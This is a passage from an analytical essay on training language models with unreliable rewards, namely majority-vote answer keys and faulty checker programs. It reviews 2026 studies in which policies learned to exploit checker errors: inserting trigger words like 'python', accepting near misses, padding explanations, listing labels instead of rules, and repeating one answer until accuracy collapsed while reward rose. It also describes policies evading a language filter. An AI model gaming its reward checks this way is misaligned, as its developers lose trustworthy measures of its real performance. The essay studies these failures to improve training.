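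The doubts about Qwen's scores apply here too, and the policy trained on the test questions, although without their answers. When Shao and colleagues repeated the method, it often failed on other model families. But Zuo and colleagues found gains on several Llama models, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved in a later experiment, so the improvement isn't confined to Qwen.

The policy could learn from such unreliable keys because most of its rewards were still correct. On AIME 2024, only 37 percent of the initial majority answers used as keys were correct, but 92 percent of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to "lucky hits", in which a wrong answer differs from a wrong key and so correctly gets a reward of 0. The policy's answers were widely scattered at first, with the most common one making up only 16.6 percent of the total, so most wrong answers didn't match the wrong key.

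Suppose 10 of 64 responses give the same wrong answer, four give the correct one and 50 give various other wrong answers. The most common answer is wrong, but the other 50 wrong responses still correctly get a reward of 0. The rewards are wrong for 14 responses and right for the other 78 percent.

That figure makes the key look better than it is. On this question, all ten rewards of 1 go to wrong responses, and the four correct responses get none. Youden's index is 1 − 10/60 − 1, or about −0.17. GRPO gives each response with the majority answer an advantage of +2.3 and every other response −0.43, so it penalizes the correct responses as much as the scattered wrong ones. Training can therefore go in the wrong direction on every question with a wrong key even when the share of right rewards is high. A high share means that the push towards the shared mistake is still weak, because few responses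 make it.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong majority. The policy's most probable answer may be wrong, or the sample may be so small that another answer wins by chance. Drawing more samples helps only with the second cause.

The gain from training also depends on the difficulty of the problems. Zuo and colleagues trained a small Qwen model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. It gained 45.4 points on the easiest problems and 16.8 on the hardest. They attribute the difference to a lack of prior knowledge. When a policy has less knowledge of a problem, fewer of its votes will also go to the correct answer.

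### How the lucky hits run out

A policy rewarded for agreeing with itself becomes more consistent, so when the key is wrong, more of its wrong answers match it and are rewarded. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a large set of mathematics problems, using majority votes as answer keys. The share of correct rewards fell from nearly 95 percent to about 80 percent, while the share of correct keys stayed at around 70 percent.

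These two shares are enough to work out what happened on the questions with wrong keys. Correct keys give only correct rewards, so every wrong reward must come from a question with a wrong key.

| Training run | Correct keys | Right rewards | Wrong rewards on questions with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues, start | 37% | 92% | 13% |
| Pan and colleagues, start | about 70% | about 95% | about 17% |
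| Pan and colleagues, end | about 70% | about 80% | about 67% |

By the end of the run, the policy was getting the wrong reward about two-thirds of the time on questions with wrong keys. If it had become fully consistent, that figure would have been 100 percent, and the overall share of right rewards would have fallen to the share of correct keys. All sampled answers to a question would then have received the same reward, so GRPO would have had no differences to learn from and the policy would have kept its mistakes.

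The trap explains why the keys stopped improving, but the training still helped. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, majority-vote training raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 27.4 to 33.1 percent for this model, from 22.8 to 30.0 for the Llama model and from 27.7 to 41.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy was higher still when they had the policy check its majority answers before using them as keys.

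Longer runs can end much worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that every self-generated reward eventually led to collapse on large datasets, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps, while the policy's reward kept rising. The share of correct keys can't exceed the share of correct rewards, so at most 48 percent of the keys were still correct. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi also cite, describes a run in which the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent as its training reward rose.

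Average accuracy can also hide losses, because a policy can become more reliable on problems it usually solves while losing the ones it solves only sometimes. In a study of three models that Gupta and Joshi describe, the models lost 21.6 percent of problems after majority-vote training and newly learned only 0.7 percent, yet pass@1 stayed flat or rose. This resembles the pass@k results of Zhu and Kang.

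A collapse to 2.4 percent accuracy is less likely with stored keys. When the policy votes on its own key, it can earn more reward by becoming more predictable, for instance by answering every question with the same number. With stored keys, that number would earn a reward only on the few questions where it matched the key. The policy can still learn every mistake in the stored keys, but it can't make the keys worse.

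Having a model write its own keys before training is therefore closer to the majority-answer run in *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao and colleagues used the untrained model's majority answers as the key for every problem, whether or not they were correct. The gain on MATH-500 was only 2 points smaller than with correct keys. This is weak evidence, since the run was short and even rewards assigned by coin flip added 21.4 points with the same model and test. But it suggests that a policy can learn a good deal from its own answer key if enough of the key is correct.

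## Training against checkers that repeat the same errors

A faulty checking program can give the same false reward on many questions, unlike a single wrong key. Two experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other on how this affects a policy. Accuracy fell almost to zero in one, while in the other the faulty checks made hardly any difference outside the training tasks.

### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

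Gupta and Joshi take their distinction between random and systematic errors from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), in which Egashira, Vero and colleagues deliberately added errors to an otherwise exact checker. The policy had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. A program can compute the correct answer, so the researchers always knew the correct reward.

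They trained two base models, one from the Qwen family and one from the OLMo family, for 500 steps. Each step used 64 new questions, with four responses per question. They chose the difficulty so that both models started at about 20 percent accuracy and reached about 90 percent when trained with an exact checker. The table shows how often a single attempt was correct after training with different planted errors.

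| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Refuses half of all correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Refuses correct answers if the response contains a certain formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10 percent of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
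| Accepts any response that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic refusals mostly delayed learning, although OLMo had not fully caught up after 500 steps. Even a checker that refused every response in English only caused a delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. After getting around the refusals, both policies went on learning arithmetic.

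When the checker accepted near misses or the word "Certainly", the policy learned to trigger the error. More and more groups then consisted entirely of rewarded responses, and the policy stopped getting better at arithmetic. With 16 attempts per question, the OLMo policy trained with a checker that accepted near misses solved 70.4 percent of the questions, fewer than the untrained model (75.8 percent).

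Accepting the word "python" led to a collapse. The researchers repeated the main experiments with other random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, and saw the same three outcomes.

### Why equally common triggers had opposite effects

To explain why one keyword stalled the policy and another ruined it, Egashira and colleagues introduced the conditional advantage. It measures whether responses that contain a trigger t are better or worse than the others in their group:

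$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here S is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage each response would get from an exact checker. Suppose two of four responses contain the trigger. The conditional advantage is +1 if those two are correct and the other two are wrong, and −1 if the reverse is true.

They then had the checker accept any response with a particular three-word phrase, and trained OLMo separately on about 60 such phrases. The untrained model used each of these phrases in 5 to 15 percent of its responses. Four of them show the pattern:

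| Phrase the checker rewards | Responses with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrase "to the result" appears when the model works through a sum properly, so rewarding it made a harmless habit more common, and training plateaued. The words "reason step by" come from the prompt, so rewarding them taught the policy to repeat the prompt instead of answering. The phrase "let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was less common. Correct responses without it earned the same reward, so the policy learned arithmetic and never adopted the phrase.

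These results show that a checker's average error rate is a poor predictor of how training will go. The checkers that rewarded "to the result" and "reason step by" made errors about equally often at the start, but one policy ended with 68 percent correct answers and the other with 2 percent. OLMo still reached 87 percent with a checker that had a much higher error rate because it accepted half of all wrong answers at random. Youden's index is no better. It starts at about 0.87 with "reason step by" as the trigger, which in the model of Rad and colleagues would mean that wrong responses die out.

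A checker that accepts fewer wrong answers can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues cut the near-miss range in half, so that the checker accepted near misses only above the correct answer, or only below it. Training went worse than with the full range, probably because all the false rewards pushed the policy's estimates in the same direction.

The consistency of an error also affects whether the policy exploits it. When the checker accepted "python" only 80 percent of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed, and at 50 percent the policy didn't exploit the error at all. Chae and colleagues counted deterministic verdicts as an advantage of executable checkers over model judges. They are an advantage for auditing, but a policy can more easily exploit a program that makes the same error every time than a judge that makes it only occasionally.

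### From keywords to shared misconceptions

None of the planted errors was a misconception. They were keywords, formats, languages, response lengths and near misses, so what follows is an inference.

With a shared misconception, the trigger is the wrong answer. Every response that contains it is wrong, so its conditional advantage is negative whenever the group also contains a correct response. In the earlier weekday group of three wrong and five correct responses, the wrong answer has a conditional advantage of −1.29. The trigger is also frequent from the start, because the policy already makes the mistake. In the phrase experiments, the triggers that led to collapse were the frequent ones with a negative conditional advantage.

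A checker built on a misread rule may be worse than one that rewards a planted keyword, because the keyword checkers still rewarded every correct response. The phrase "let me verify" faded because correct responses earned just as much without it. The weekday checker built on a misread rule gives correct responses no reward, so only responses that share the misreading are rewarded, even if they are rare. The Sudoku checker that ignores subgrids is closer to the keyword experiments, since correct grids still earn the reward.

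On the other hand, the damage would probably be limited to the affected questions. A policy can put a keyword into its response to any question, but misreading "between" earns reward only on questions that depend on the word's meaning. Accuracy on those questions could fall to zero while the overall average hardly changed. Accuracy also has less room to fall, since a policy that already gives the wrong answer four times in five can lose at most 20 points on these questions, plus whatever it would have learned from a correct checker.

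Majority-vote training offers some evidence on triggers that are frequent from the start, since it rewards the policy's most common answer. In one run in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, nearly all the majority answers to problems from AIME 2025 were wrong. The policy came to give its majority answer almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. The run in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) that ended at 2.4 percent accuracy did so because the policy answered "1" to nearly every question, and 1 was correct for about 2.4 percent of them. Unlike majority voting, a fixed checker would not start rewarding a new wrong answer because the policy had come to favour it, but both runs show that a policy can end up repeating an answer it already favoured almost every time.

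A more capable policy isn't necessarily safer. Egashira and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a version of the model already trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python", so that error had no effect. But accepting near misses made it collapse at every tolerance they tried except the narrowest, 0.01 percent, where it plateaued. They suggest that this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them gave it little training signal to improve. Real checkers can also accept near misses. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that found a mathematics checker accepting answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

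### Real tests that let wrong programs pass

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring errors. MBPP, a set of introductory Python tasks, comes with about three tests per task, and many wrong programs pass them. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 tasks under two conditions, one rewarding programs that passed the original tests and the other rewarding programs that passed the additional tests. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and the 400 training steps.

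Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the stricter ones. But on 292 tasks that neither policy had trained on, scored with the additional tests, the policy trained on the stricter tests was only 0.20 points ahead. The 95 percent upper bound on this difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for a harmless effect.

Zhang then reviewed all 2,821 programs that earned a reward on the original tests but failed the additional ones. About 48 percent contained real bugs, with an interval from 36 to 61 percent. Many of the others failed even though their code was acceptable, for example because an additional test was wrong or used an input that the task didn't allow. So a good part of the 8.37 points may have gone to acceptable programs. For two other small models, from the DeepSeek-Coder and Llama families, the shares with real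 bugs were 45 and 63 percent.

The share of false positives among rewarded programs changed little during training, from 14.5 percent in the first quarter to 15.2 percent in the last. The policy had plenty of opportunity to learn from them. In 11.9 percent of the groups in which any program passed the original tests, every passing program was a false positive, so GRPO gave positive advantage only to false positives. Runs of 800 steps with the DeepSeek-Coder and Llama models showed no growth either, although a rise of four points in the Llama runs could easily have gone undetected.

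The models also made these errors before training. Zhang took 11 errors that training kept rewarding, sampled new programs from the three untrained models, and kept the ones that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. For nine of the 11 errors, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these programs as after training. Zhang concludes that the tests selected errors the models already made rather than introducing new ones.

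The policy made the mistakes that the tests accepted, and models from three developers made some of the same ones. This supports the premise of the argument about shared misconceptions, but not the prediction that such mistakes then become more frequent.

### How much the null result can bear

However, the experiment was small, and training didn't change the models much. Both policies improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on the other held-out tasks, or about two points overall. The upper bound of 0.75 points is therefore more than a third of the total gain from training.

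The policy also saw each task only a few times. Zhang's 2,821 false positives were 8.82 percent of all responses, which implies about 32,000 responses across five runs, or 16 per step. With groups of eight, that is two tasks per step and roughly three visits to each task per run. Egashira and colleagues used 128,000 responses per run, 20 times as many as in each of Zhang's runs. A false reward has little chance to change how a policy solves a task if the policy encounters it on only three visits.

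The experiment also doesn't cover wrong expected outputs, the error that a shared misconception would most likely cause. People wrote the original MBPP tests, and the tests' main flaw is that they lack inputs that would expose wrong programs. Correct programs usually still pass, so training doesn't discourage them.

There is weak evidence of harm where one would expect it. On 47 held-out tasks whose original tests also let wrong programs through, the policy trained on the stricter tests was 1.6 points ahead, compared with 0.03 points on the other held-out MBPP tasks. But five tasks account for 60 percent of this effect, Zhang made the comparison after seeing the data, and the difference was reversed for the DeepSeek-Coder model (−1.4 points).

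### Checkers that overlook padding

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared several faulty checkers with an exact one on a different kind of task. The task used sets of rules that allow or block an action according to ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The policy had to explain each decision by naming the features that determined it. The features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can work out exactly which ones matter. The true score combines how many of the named features matter with how completely the explanation covers a sufficient set of reasons.

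A Qwen3-4B model first trained on examples scored 0.731 on rule sets kept out of training. After 150 training steps with the exact checker, it averaged 0.871. One faulty checker tested only whether the features the policy named were enough to determine the decision, so it didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to name nearly every feature. In two runs, the average number of features named rose from between five and six to 7.5 and 8.6, and the true score fell to 0.667 and 0.639. In the run that ended at 0.667, the faulty checker gave the policy a score of 0.940.

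Another checker worked from a copy of the rules with one rule missing, as if its author had forgotten it. This did no measurable harm, with final scores of 0.875 and 0.840. Arunkumar and colleagues explain the difference by the checkers' selection error, the probability that a checker prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. Selection error was 0.208 for the checker that overlooked padding, and 0.042 and 0.023 for two examples of a missing rule. Under GRPO, a checker that gives wrong scores but usually ranks explanations correctly can still train a policy well.

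This result does not show that a forgotten rule is harmless in general. The policy probably had no tendency to forget the same rule, so this was not a shared misconception. The final test also used other rule sets, where a mistake about one rule would hardly show.

Arunkumar and colleagues found that the selection error, together with whether a checker scores too high or too low on average, predicted the type of outcome. The size of the damage varied much more. The checker that overlooked padding lowered the true score by 0.218 points in the original setup, but by between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten runs with different software and models. Checkers can also do harm without scoring too high. One that misread each feature with a probability of 15 percent, and so garbled about 80 percent of responses, left the policy at 0.678 and 0.648, almost as low as with the checker that overlooked padding.

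Greater competence again made the policy more vulnerable to the faulty checker. The checker barely reduced the score of another model, Phi-3.5-mini, when that model started at 0.672. After longer preliminary training raised the starting score to 0.764, the same checker reduced the model's score by 0.087.

### When a repeated error changes the policy

The main difference between the experiments is probably how widely a single behaviour is rewarded. In the arithmetic task, one habit earned false rewards on every question, and naming extra features had much the same effect in the access-rules experiment. In MBPP, each task's tests have their own gap. A program that mishandles negative numbers may pass on one task and fail on the next, so there is no general habit to learn.

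A measurement in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* supports this explanation. Using responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the researchers reversed about 20 percent of the rewards and compared the update with the one from correct rewards. When they reversed rewards at random, the two updates pointed in the same direction on average (a cosine of about 1). When they marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest wrong ones correct, the cosine fell to 0.29. With 31 percent of the rewards reversed by this rule, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly against the correct one. These figures describe single updates, not a whole training run.

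*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* also reports that in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own responses account for less than 1 percent of the change in how the policy answers it. A wrong reward on one question therefore barely affects the policy's answers even to that question, unless wrong rewards on other questions change them in the same direction. Zhang's batches had about two tasks per step, too few for the other tasks to outweigh a wrong reward in this way. If the errors cancelled there, they did so over many steps.

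Natural errors can also grow when the same habit earns reward on every problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark in which the policy should find a logical rule, but the checker only tests whether its answer labels each example correctly. Policies learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule, and the reward and the true score diverged from about step 250.

Model-written checkers could produce either kind of error. If an author model omits a test for an empty list in one programming task, the result should resemble Zhang's, with the policy collecting some undeserved reward but otherwise changing little. The weekday checker is more like the arithmetic experiments. It rewards the same misreading on many pairs of dates, and the policy can encounter it thousands of times. The same risk arises wherever one checker grades all the problems from a generator.

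Developers cannot easily tell in advance which kind of error a checker makes. Computing a conditional advantage or a selection error requires knowing which responses are truly correct, and Zhang could find the gaps in the original tests only because better tests existed. If a developer asks another model for the missing verdicts and that model shares the misconception, it will mark the wrong answer as correct, and the computed conditional advantage of the misconception will be positive.

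## Whether writing a checker is easier than writing the answer

How much repeated errors matter depends partly on how often author models write faulty checkers. People who trust executable checkers expect faulty checkers to be rarer than wrong answers, because they think checking is easier than solving. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generator-verifier gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to psychology, where people can recognize things they can't recall, and to the P versus NP problem in computer science, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

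Definitions for language models vary. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model has a gap if selecting one of n answers makes it right more often than answering once:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ver}}(\theta, n) > \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{gen}}(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. This definition counts taking the most common answer as a way to select, so a model can have a gap without examining any of its answers. Such a gap is weak evidence that the model could write a sound checker.

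### Three claims about checking

"Checking is easier than solving" can mean at least three things:

- A solution is cheaper to check than to find. Checking a filled Sudoku grid takes a few comparisons, while filling it can take a long search.
- The rule is easier to write than the answer. A model that knows the rules of Sudoku can write a checker for puzzles it couldn't solve.
- Executed code avoids the slips that models make in long reasoning. A model that multiplies two large numbers step by step may drop a carry, but a program won't.

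If a solution is quick to check, the key is no longer wrong just because the author failed to find one, and the checker can accept every valid solution. If the checking rule is easy to write, the author doesn't need to know how to solve the problem. Running the checker removes calculation and bookkeeping errors.

A task from He and colleagues shows how these differ. It asks for the minimum cost of a path from the top left to the bottom right of a grid, moving only right or down:

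$$\begin{pmatrix}2&7&3&1\\5&1&8&4\\3&6&2&9\\1&4&7&2\end{pmatrix}$$

A model that always takes the step that adds least to the total gets 25. The best path goes straight down and then right, for a total of 24. The checker finds this with dynamic programming, which works out the lowest total for reaching each square in turn. Execution helps here, but not because the answer is easy to check. The response is a single number, and the program can confirm that 24 is the minimum only by ruling out every path with a lower total, which amounts to solving the problem.

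The question, as He and colleagues print it, doesn't specify whether the starting square counts towards the cost. Their checker counts it. A checker that left it out would be equally exact but would return 22. Every path begins on that square, so the two readings give different answers on every grid, and computation can't settle which one the question means.

The other two advantages of checkers don't remove a misreading either. A Sudoku checker that omits the subgrid condition is even easier to write than a correct one, and takes less work to apply. All three claims compare only the work that remains once the author knows what counts as correct, and the author has to work that out before writing either an answer key or a checker. *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that even the expected output for a single test input puts somebody's intention into a form that a computer can check.

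The best argument for checkers comes from Littlewood and Miller's model. Answering a question and writing its checker are two different methods, each with its own difficulty function. A Sudoku that the policy can't solve is no harder to check than an easy one, so the covariance between the two kinds of error could be close to zero even if the same model does both jobs. A developer would then get much of the benefit of a second model without using one. But if the model misreads the question the same way in both jobs, the answer and the checker will both be wrong.

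Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misreads 3 percent of the questions it writes keys and checkers for. When it reads a question correctly, its answer is right 85 percent of the time and its checker is sound 98 percent of the time. About 18 percent of its answer keys and 5 percent of its checkers would then be wrong. But misreadings would cause about a sixth of the wrong keys and three-fifths of the wrong checkers. A wrong checker is therefore more likely than a wrong key to contain an error that a related policy shares.

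A model that writes both the task and its answer key can still get a public rule wrong or use a word in an unusual sense. If the policy interprets the word the same way, it earns the reward, and training reinforces a usage that people will later find wrong.

### How well models check answers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems from nine datasets and judge one another's solutions. They measured verifier gain, the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. If a model solves 60 percent of problems and 75 percent of the solutions a judge accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points.

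Gains were higher for Sudoku, school and competition mathematics, and 3SAT, a puzzle of assigning true or false to variables so that a list of logical conditions holds. They were lower for matrix multiplication, where Lu and colleagues see no shortcut for checking, and for questions about science or social science. A model usually has to know a fact to recognize that a claim about it is wrong. *The Future of Facts* found a gap for facts too, but only during a certain stage of a model's exposure to the data. It also cites research on other tasks in which models were better at generating answers than at verifying them.

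Models gained least from judging their own solutions and most from judging those of other families. Judges accepted more wrong solutions from solvers whose solutions more closely resembled their own. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their family. So the advantage of checking seems to shrink when the judge and solver are related, which is when shared misconceptions matter most.

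Shared misconceptions are only one possible reason. Qwen3 models already checked their work in 96 percent of the solutions they wrote, so a second check by the same model may find little that the first check missed. The judges also read finished solutions, whereas the author of a checker program writes it before the policy has answered.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for difficult mathematics. Three models solved problems and then judged each step of their own solutions. They consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. However, a model that gets 70 percent of its steps right can judge 70 percent correctly by accepting every step. The models did better than that, but this doesn't show that they were good at noticing their own mistakes.

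*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that a model can check answers it can't produce. It tested models on finding Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. After training on pairs of better and worse responses, the models accurately told correct cycles from wrong ones, even though they couldn't produce a single correct cycle. This supports the idea that checking can be easier than solving when a task has a clear rule, but it doesn't test whether a model would infer the right rule from an ambiguous description.

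Checking also takes less computation than solving. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), GPT-4o used 193 tokens per problem to check a small model's solutions and 483 to solve the problems itself, and final accuracy on the 181 mathematics problems was the same either way.

### How well models write rules

One can test whether the rule is easier to write than the answer by asking the same model for both. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this with 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language that also supports formal proofs. For each task, models wrote a program and, separately, a specification consisting of a pre-condition for the inputs and a post-condition that the output must satisfy. OpenAI's o3 wrote a correct program for 72.6 percent of the tasks but a correct specification for only 52.3 percent, the opposite of what one would expect if rules were easier to write.

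One of the tasks is to remove the element at a given position from a list. The program is a single call to a built-in function, but the post-condition has to require that the list gets shorter by one, that the elements before the position stay the same, and that the later ones shift one place toward the front. When removing the 3 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], a condition that omits the last requirement will accept [1, 2, 4, 4] as well as the correct [1, 2, 4, 5].

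The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a program only had to produce the right outputs on a handful of tests, while a specification also had to reject wrong outputs. A checker for reinforcement learning can be an ordinary Python program, which is probably easier for most models to write than a Lean specification. But showing the models a correct program barely improved their specifications and sometimes made them worse, so not knowing the solution doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

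In *VERINA*, o3 got both the program and the specification right on 41.2 percent of tasks. Given its separate success rates, the expected figure would be about 38 percent if its errors on the two were independent. It got both wrong on about 16 percent of tasks, compared with an expected 13. Shared difficulty would produce an excess like this, but with only 189 tasks it could be chance. It's also unknown how many of the wrong specifications would have accepted the wrong programs.

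Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, tested something closer to a training checker. They gave 24 models 40 task descriptions and asked for pre- and post-conditions written as Python functions that return true or false. They had rewritten the tasks from a public benchmark so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 78 percent of its conditions correct on average. The best open models reached 47 percent, though many of their failures came from malformed code rather than wrong conditions. No model got every task right, even with ten attempts at each.

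A condition can be too lenient or too strict. Prasetya and colleagues illustrate this with a program that returns the largest number in a list. If the condition only requires the result to be at least as large as every element, it accepts 20 for the list [5, 2, 10]. If the condition's author assumes the result can't be negative, it rejects −2 for [−5, −2, −10]. If used as training checkers, the lenient condition would give false positives and the strict one false negatives.

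The hardest task was to find the string with the longest "stutter", which the description defines as a run of the same letter. None of the 24 models solved it in ten attempts. Solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 passed 93 percent of the tests but failed three that checked whether only letters count. The two models come from different developers, but both overlooked that "11", unlike "ii", isn't a stutter. If a policy made the same mistake, a checker built on either solution would reward it. Prasetya and colleagues note that a human programmer might also overlook this detail.

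Other errors were less clear-cut. One task was to replace spaces with dashes, and some of Claude's conditions treated a vertical tab as a space, which the description arguably allows. In another task, conditions failed because the computer rounded its numbers, much like the cosine comparisons in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Using code therefore doesn't prevent every calculation error, and can introduce new ones.

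These errors were easy to miss in testing. Of Claude's post-conditions that passed all the handwritten tests, 9.6 percent failed on additional, automatically generated tests, even though the handwritten tests covered every branch of the programs. The researchers could use the additional tests only because they had written correct conditions themselves, which supplied the right verdicts.

Conditions for real software are harder to write and to assess. *Intent Formalization* reports that model-written post-conditions caught one in eight of the real Java bugs collected in Defects4J. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of 420 tasks from 121 software projects, notes that there is no single correct specification for judging whether a condition is complete.

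A formal proof doesn't solve the problem, because it only shows that a program satisfies the condition somebody wrote. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a condition that wrongly allowed results below −1. The proof system accepted the program, and only tests revealed that the condition was too weak.

### Better models and different readings

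Newer models write specifications much better, so the 2025 results understate the case for checkers. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three coding agents write Lean specifications for the 161 tasks in the CLEVER benchmark. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and could use Lean's error messages as they worked. In its best single run, the Claude agent wrote a specification that counted as a valid reading of the description for 97.5 percent of the tasks.

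The human-written specifications were worse. Sosso and colleagues concluded that 80 of the 161 were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's developers accepted all 80 findings. Having a human write the rule therefore doesn't guarantee that it is correct. This result gives the opposing view considerable support, although the agents judged the validity of their own specifications. The researchers inspected the Claude agent's work, but they would have missed any misreading that seemed natural to both them and the agent.

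An agent's specification counted as a match only if the agent proved in Lean that it was equivalent to the human one. Of the 80 tasks where the human specification was sound, at least one agent wrote a valid specification for 79, but only 68 had a proven match. When the Claude agent didn't prove a match, it was more often because the two specifications reflected different interpretations of the description than because a proof failed, which was rare. The interpretations differed, for instance, in how to treat unusual inputs, and both could be defensible.

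Better instructions reduced the agent's errors but not these differences. Sosso and colleagues gave it guidelines, examples and test cases. The number of tasks on which it found a mistake in its own specification fell from 10 to 2, while the number on which its reading merely differed from the human one rose from 22 to 31. They also asked it to list every admissible reading of the tasks on which its specification had not matched in the guided run. On the 24 of these with a sound human specification, one of its readings matched for only nine, and the agent had already matched five of those nine in its first run, before it had the guidelines. The shift is what the invented example would predict: as models make fewer mistakes in writing rules, interpretation accounts for more of what is left. (A different but defensible reading is not yet a misconception, but it can still refuse the reward to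 a response that does what the user wanted.)

### What ReSyn tested

ReSyn, the project from which the grid task comes, tried to measure the value of model-written checkers in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 did nearly all the work of creating the tasks:

1. He and colleagues showed Claude one problem from each part of two reasoning benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and KOR-Bench, and had it suggest topics. They added others by hand, for a total of around 100 keywords such as "graph coloring" and "date calculation".
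2. Claude wrote eight environments for each keyword. Each consisted of Python code that generates problems, turns them into questions and checks the responses.
3. Claude then judged the environments. Either the checker had to work without a reference answer, or the task had to be much easier with a computer than by hand. The questions had to be clear and free of loopholes. Claude revised environments that failed, and the researchers discarded those that failed again.
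4. The remaining programs generated problems at five levels of difficulty.
5. Claude tried to solve the problems, and its own checkers graded the answers. He and colleagues kept an environment only if Claude's success rate fell significantly as the difficulty rose.

Of roughly 800 environments, 418 were left. He and colleagues used 16,000 problems from these to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 400 steps with a variant of GRPO. Accuracy rose from 65.9 to 75.2 percent on BBH, from 82.3 to 91.4 percent on the school mathematics test GSM8K, and from 9.8 to 14.0 percent on AIME 2024. Some of the environments' topics came from BBH, but the mathematics tests are further from the training tasks. Any errors in the checkers didn't prevent substantial improvement.

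To find out why the method worked, He and colleagues replaced the checkers with two kinds of answer key. Claude wrote and ran code to produce one kind and reasoned in words to produce the other. They left any wrong rewards in place in all three versions, because part of their claim was that checkers would contain fewer errors. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting policies on BBH and its harder successor, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH).

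| What determined the reward | BBH | BBEH |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 65.9% | 11.2% |
| Checker written by Claude | 75.24% | 14.61% |
| Answer that Claude computed with code | 74.94% | 14.24% |
| Answer that Claude reasoned out in words | 68.83% | 14.33% |

He and colleagues interpret this as support for the generator-verifier gap, but the BBH figures mainly show the benefit of running code. Reasoned answers improved the policy by 2.9 points, and computing the answers with code added another 6.1. Replacing the computed answers with checkers added only 0.3 points, which is less than the 0.5 margin of error that He and colleagues report for their main BBH results.

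On BBEH, the three policies score within 0.4 points of each other, with reasoned answers doing slightly better than computed ones. Training with checkers scores 14.3 percent in the main results and 14.61 percent in the comparison of reward types, so a difference of a few tenths of a point means little. The policy may also have been too weak for the benchmark to distinguish the rewards, since always giving the most common answer for each type of task would score 13.1 percent.

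Another experiment by He and colleagues suggests that chance differences between runs can be larger than this. They kept the number of problems constant and varied the number of environments. The policy reached 75.19 percent on BBH with 400 environments, 69.85 with 100 and 71.20 with 25. Variety evidently helps, but 25 environments probably aren't better than 100 in general. If the choice of environments or the training run can shift the result by more than a point, a difference of 0.3 is too small to show that checkers are better than computed answers.

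During training, accuracy on problems held out from ReSyn's own environments also rose fastest for the policy trained with checkers. If Claude's checkers graded those problems, this is weaker evidence than the BBH result, because that policy would have been trained to pass the same kind of check.

### Why the checkers added so little

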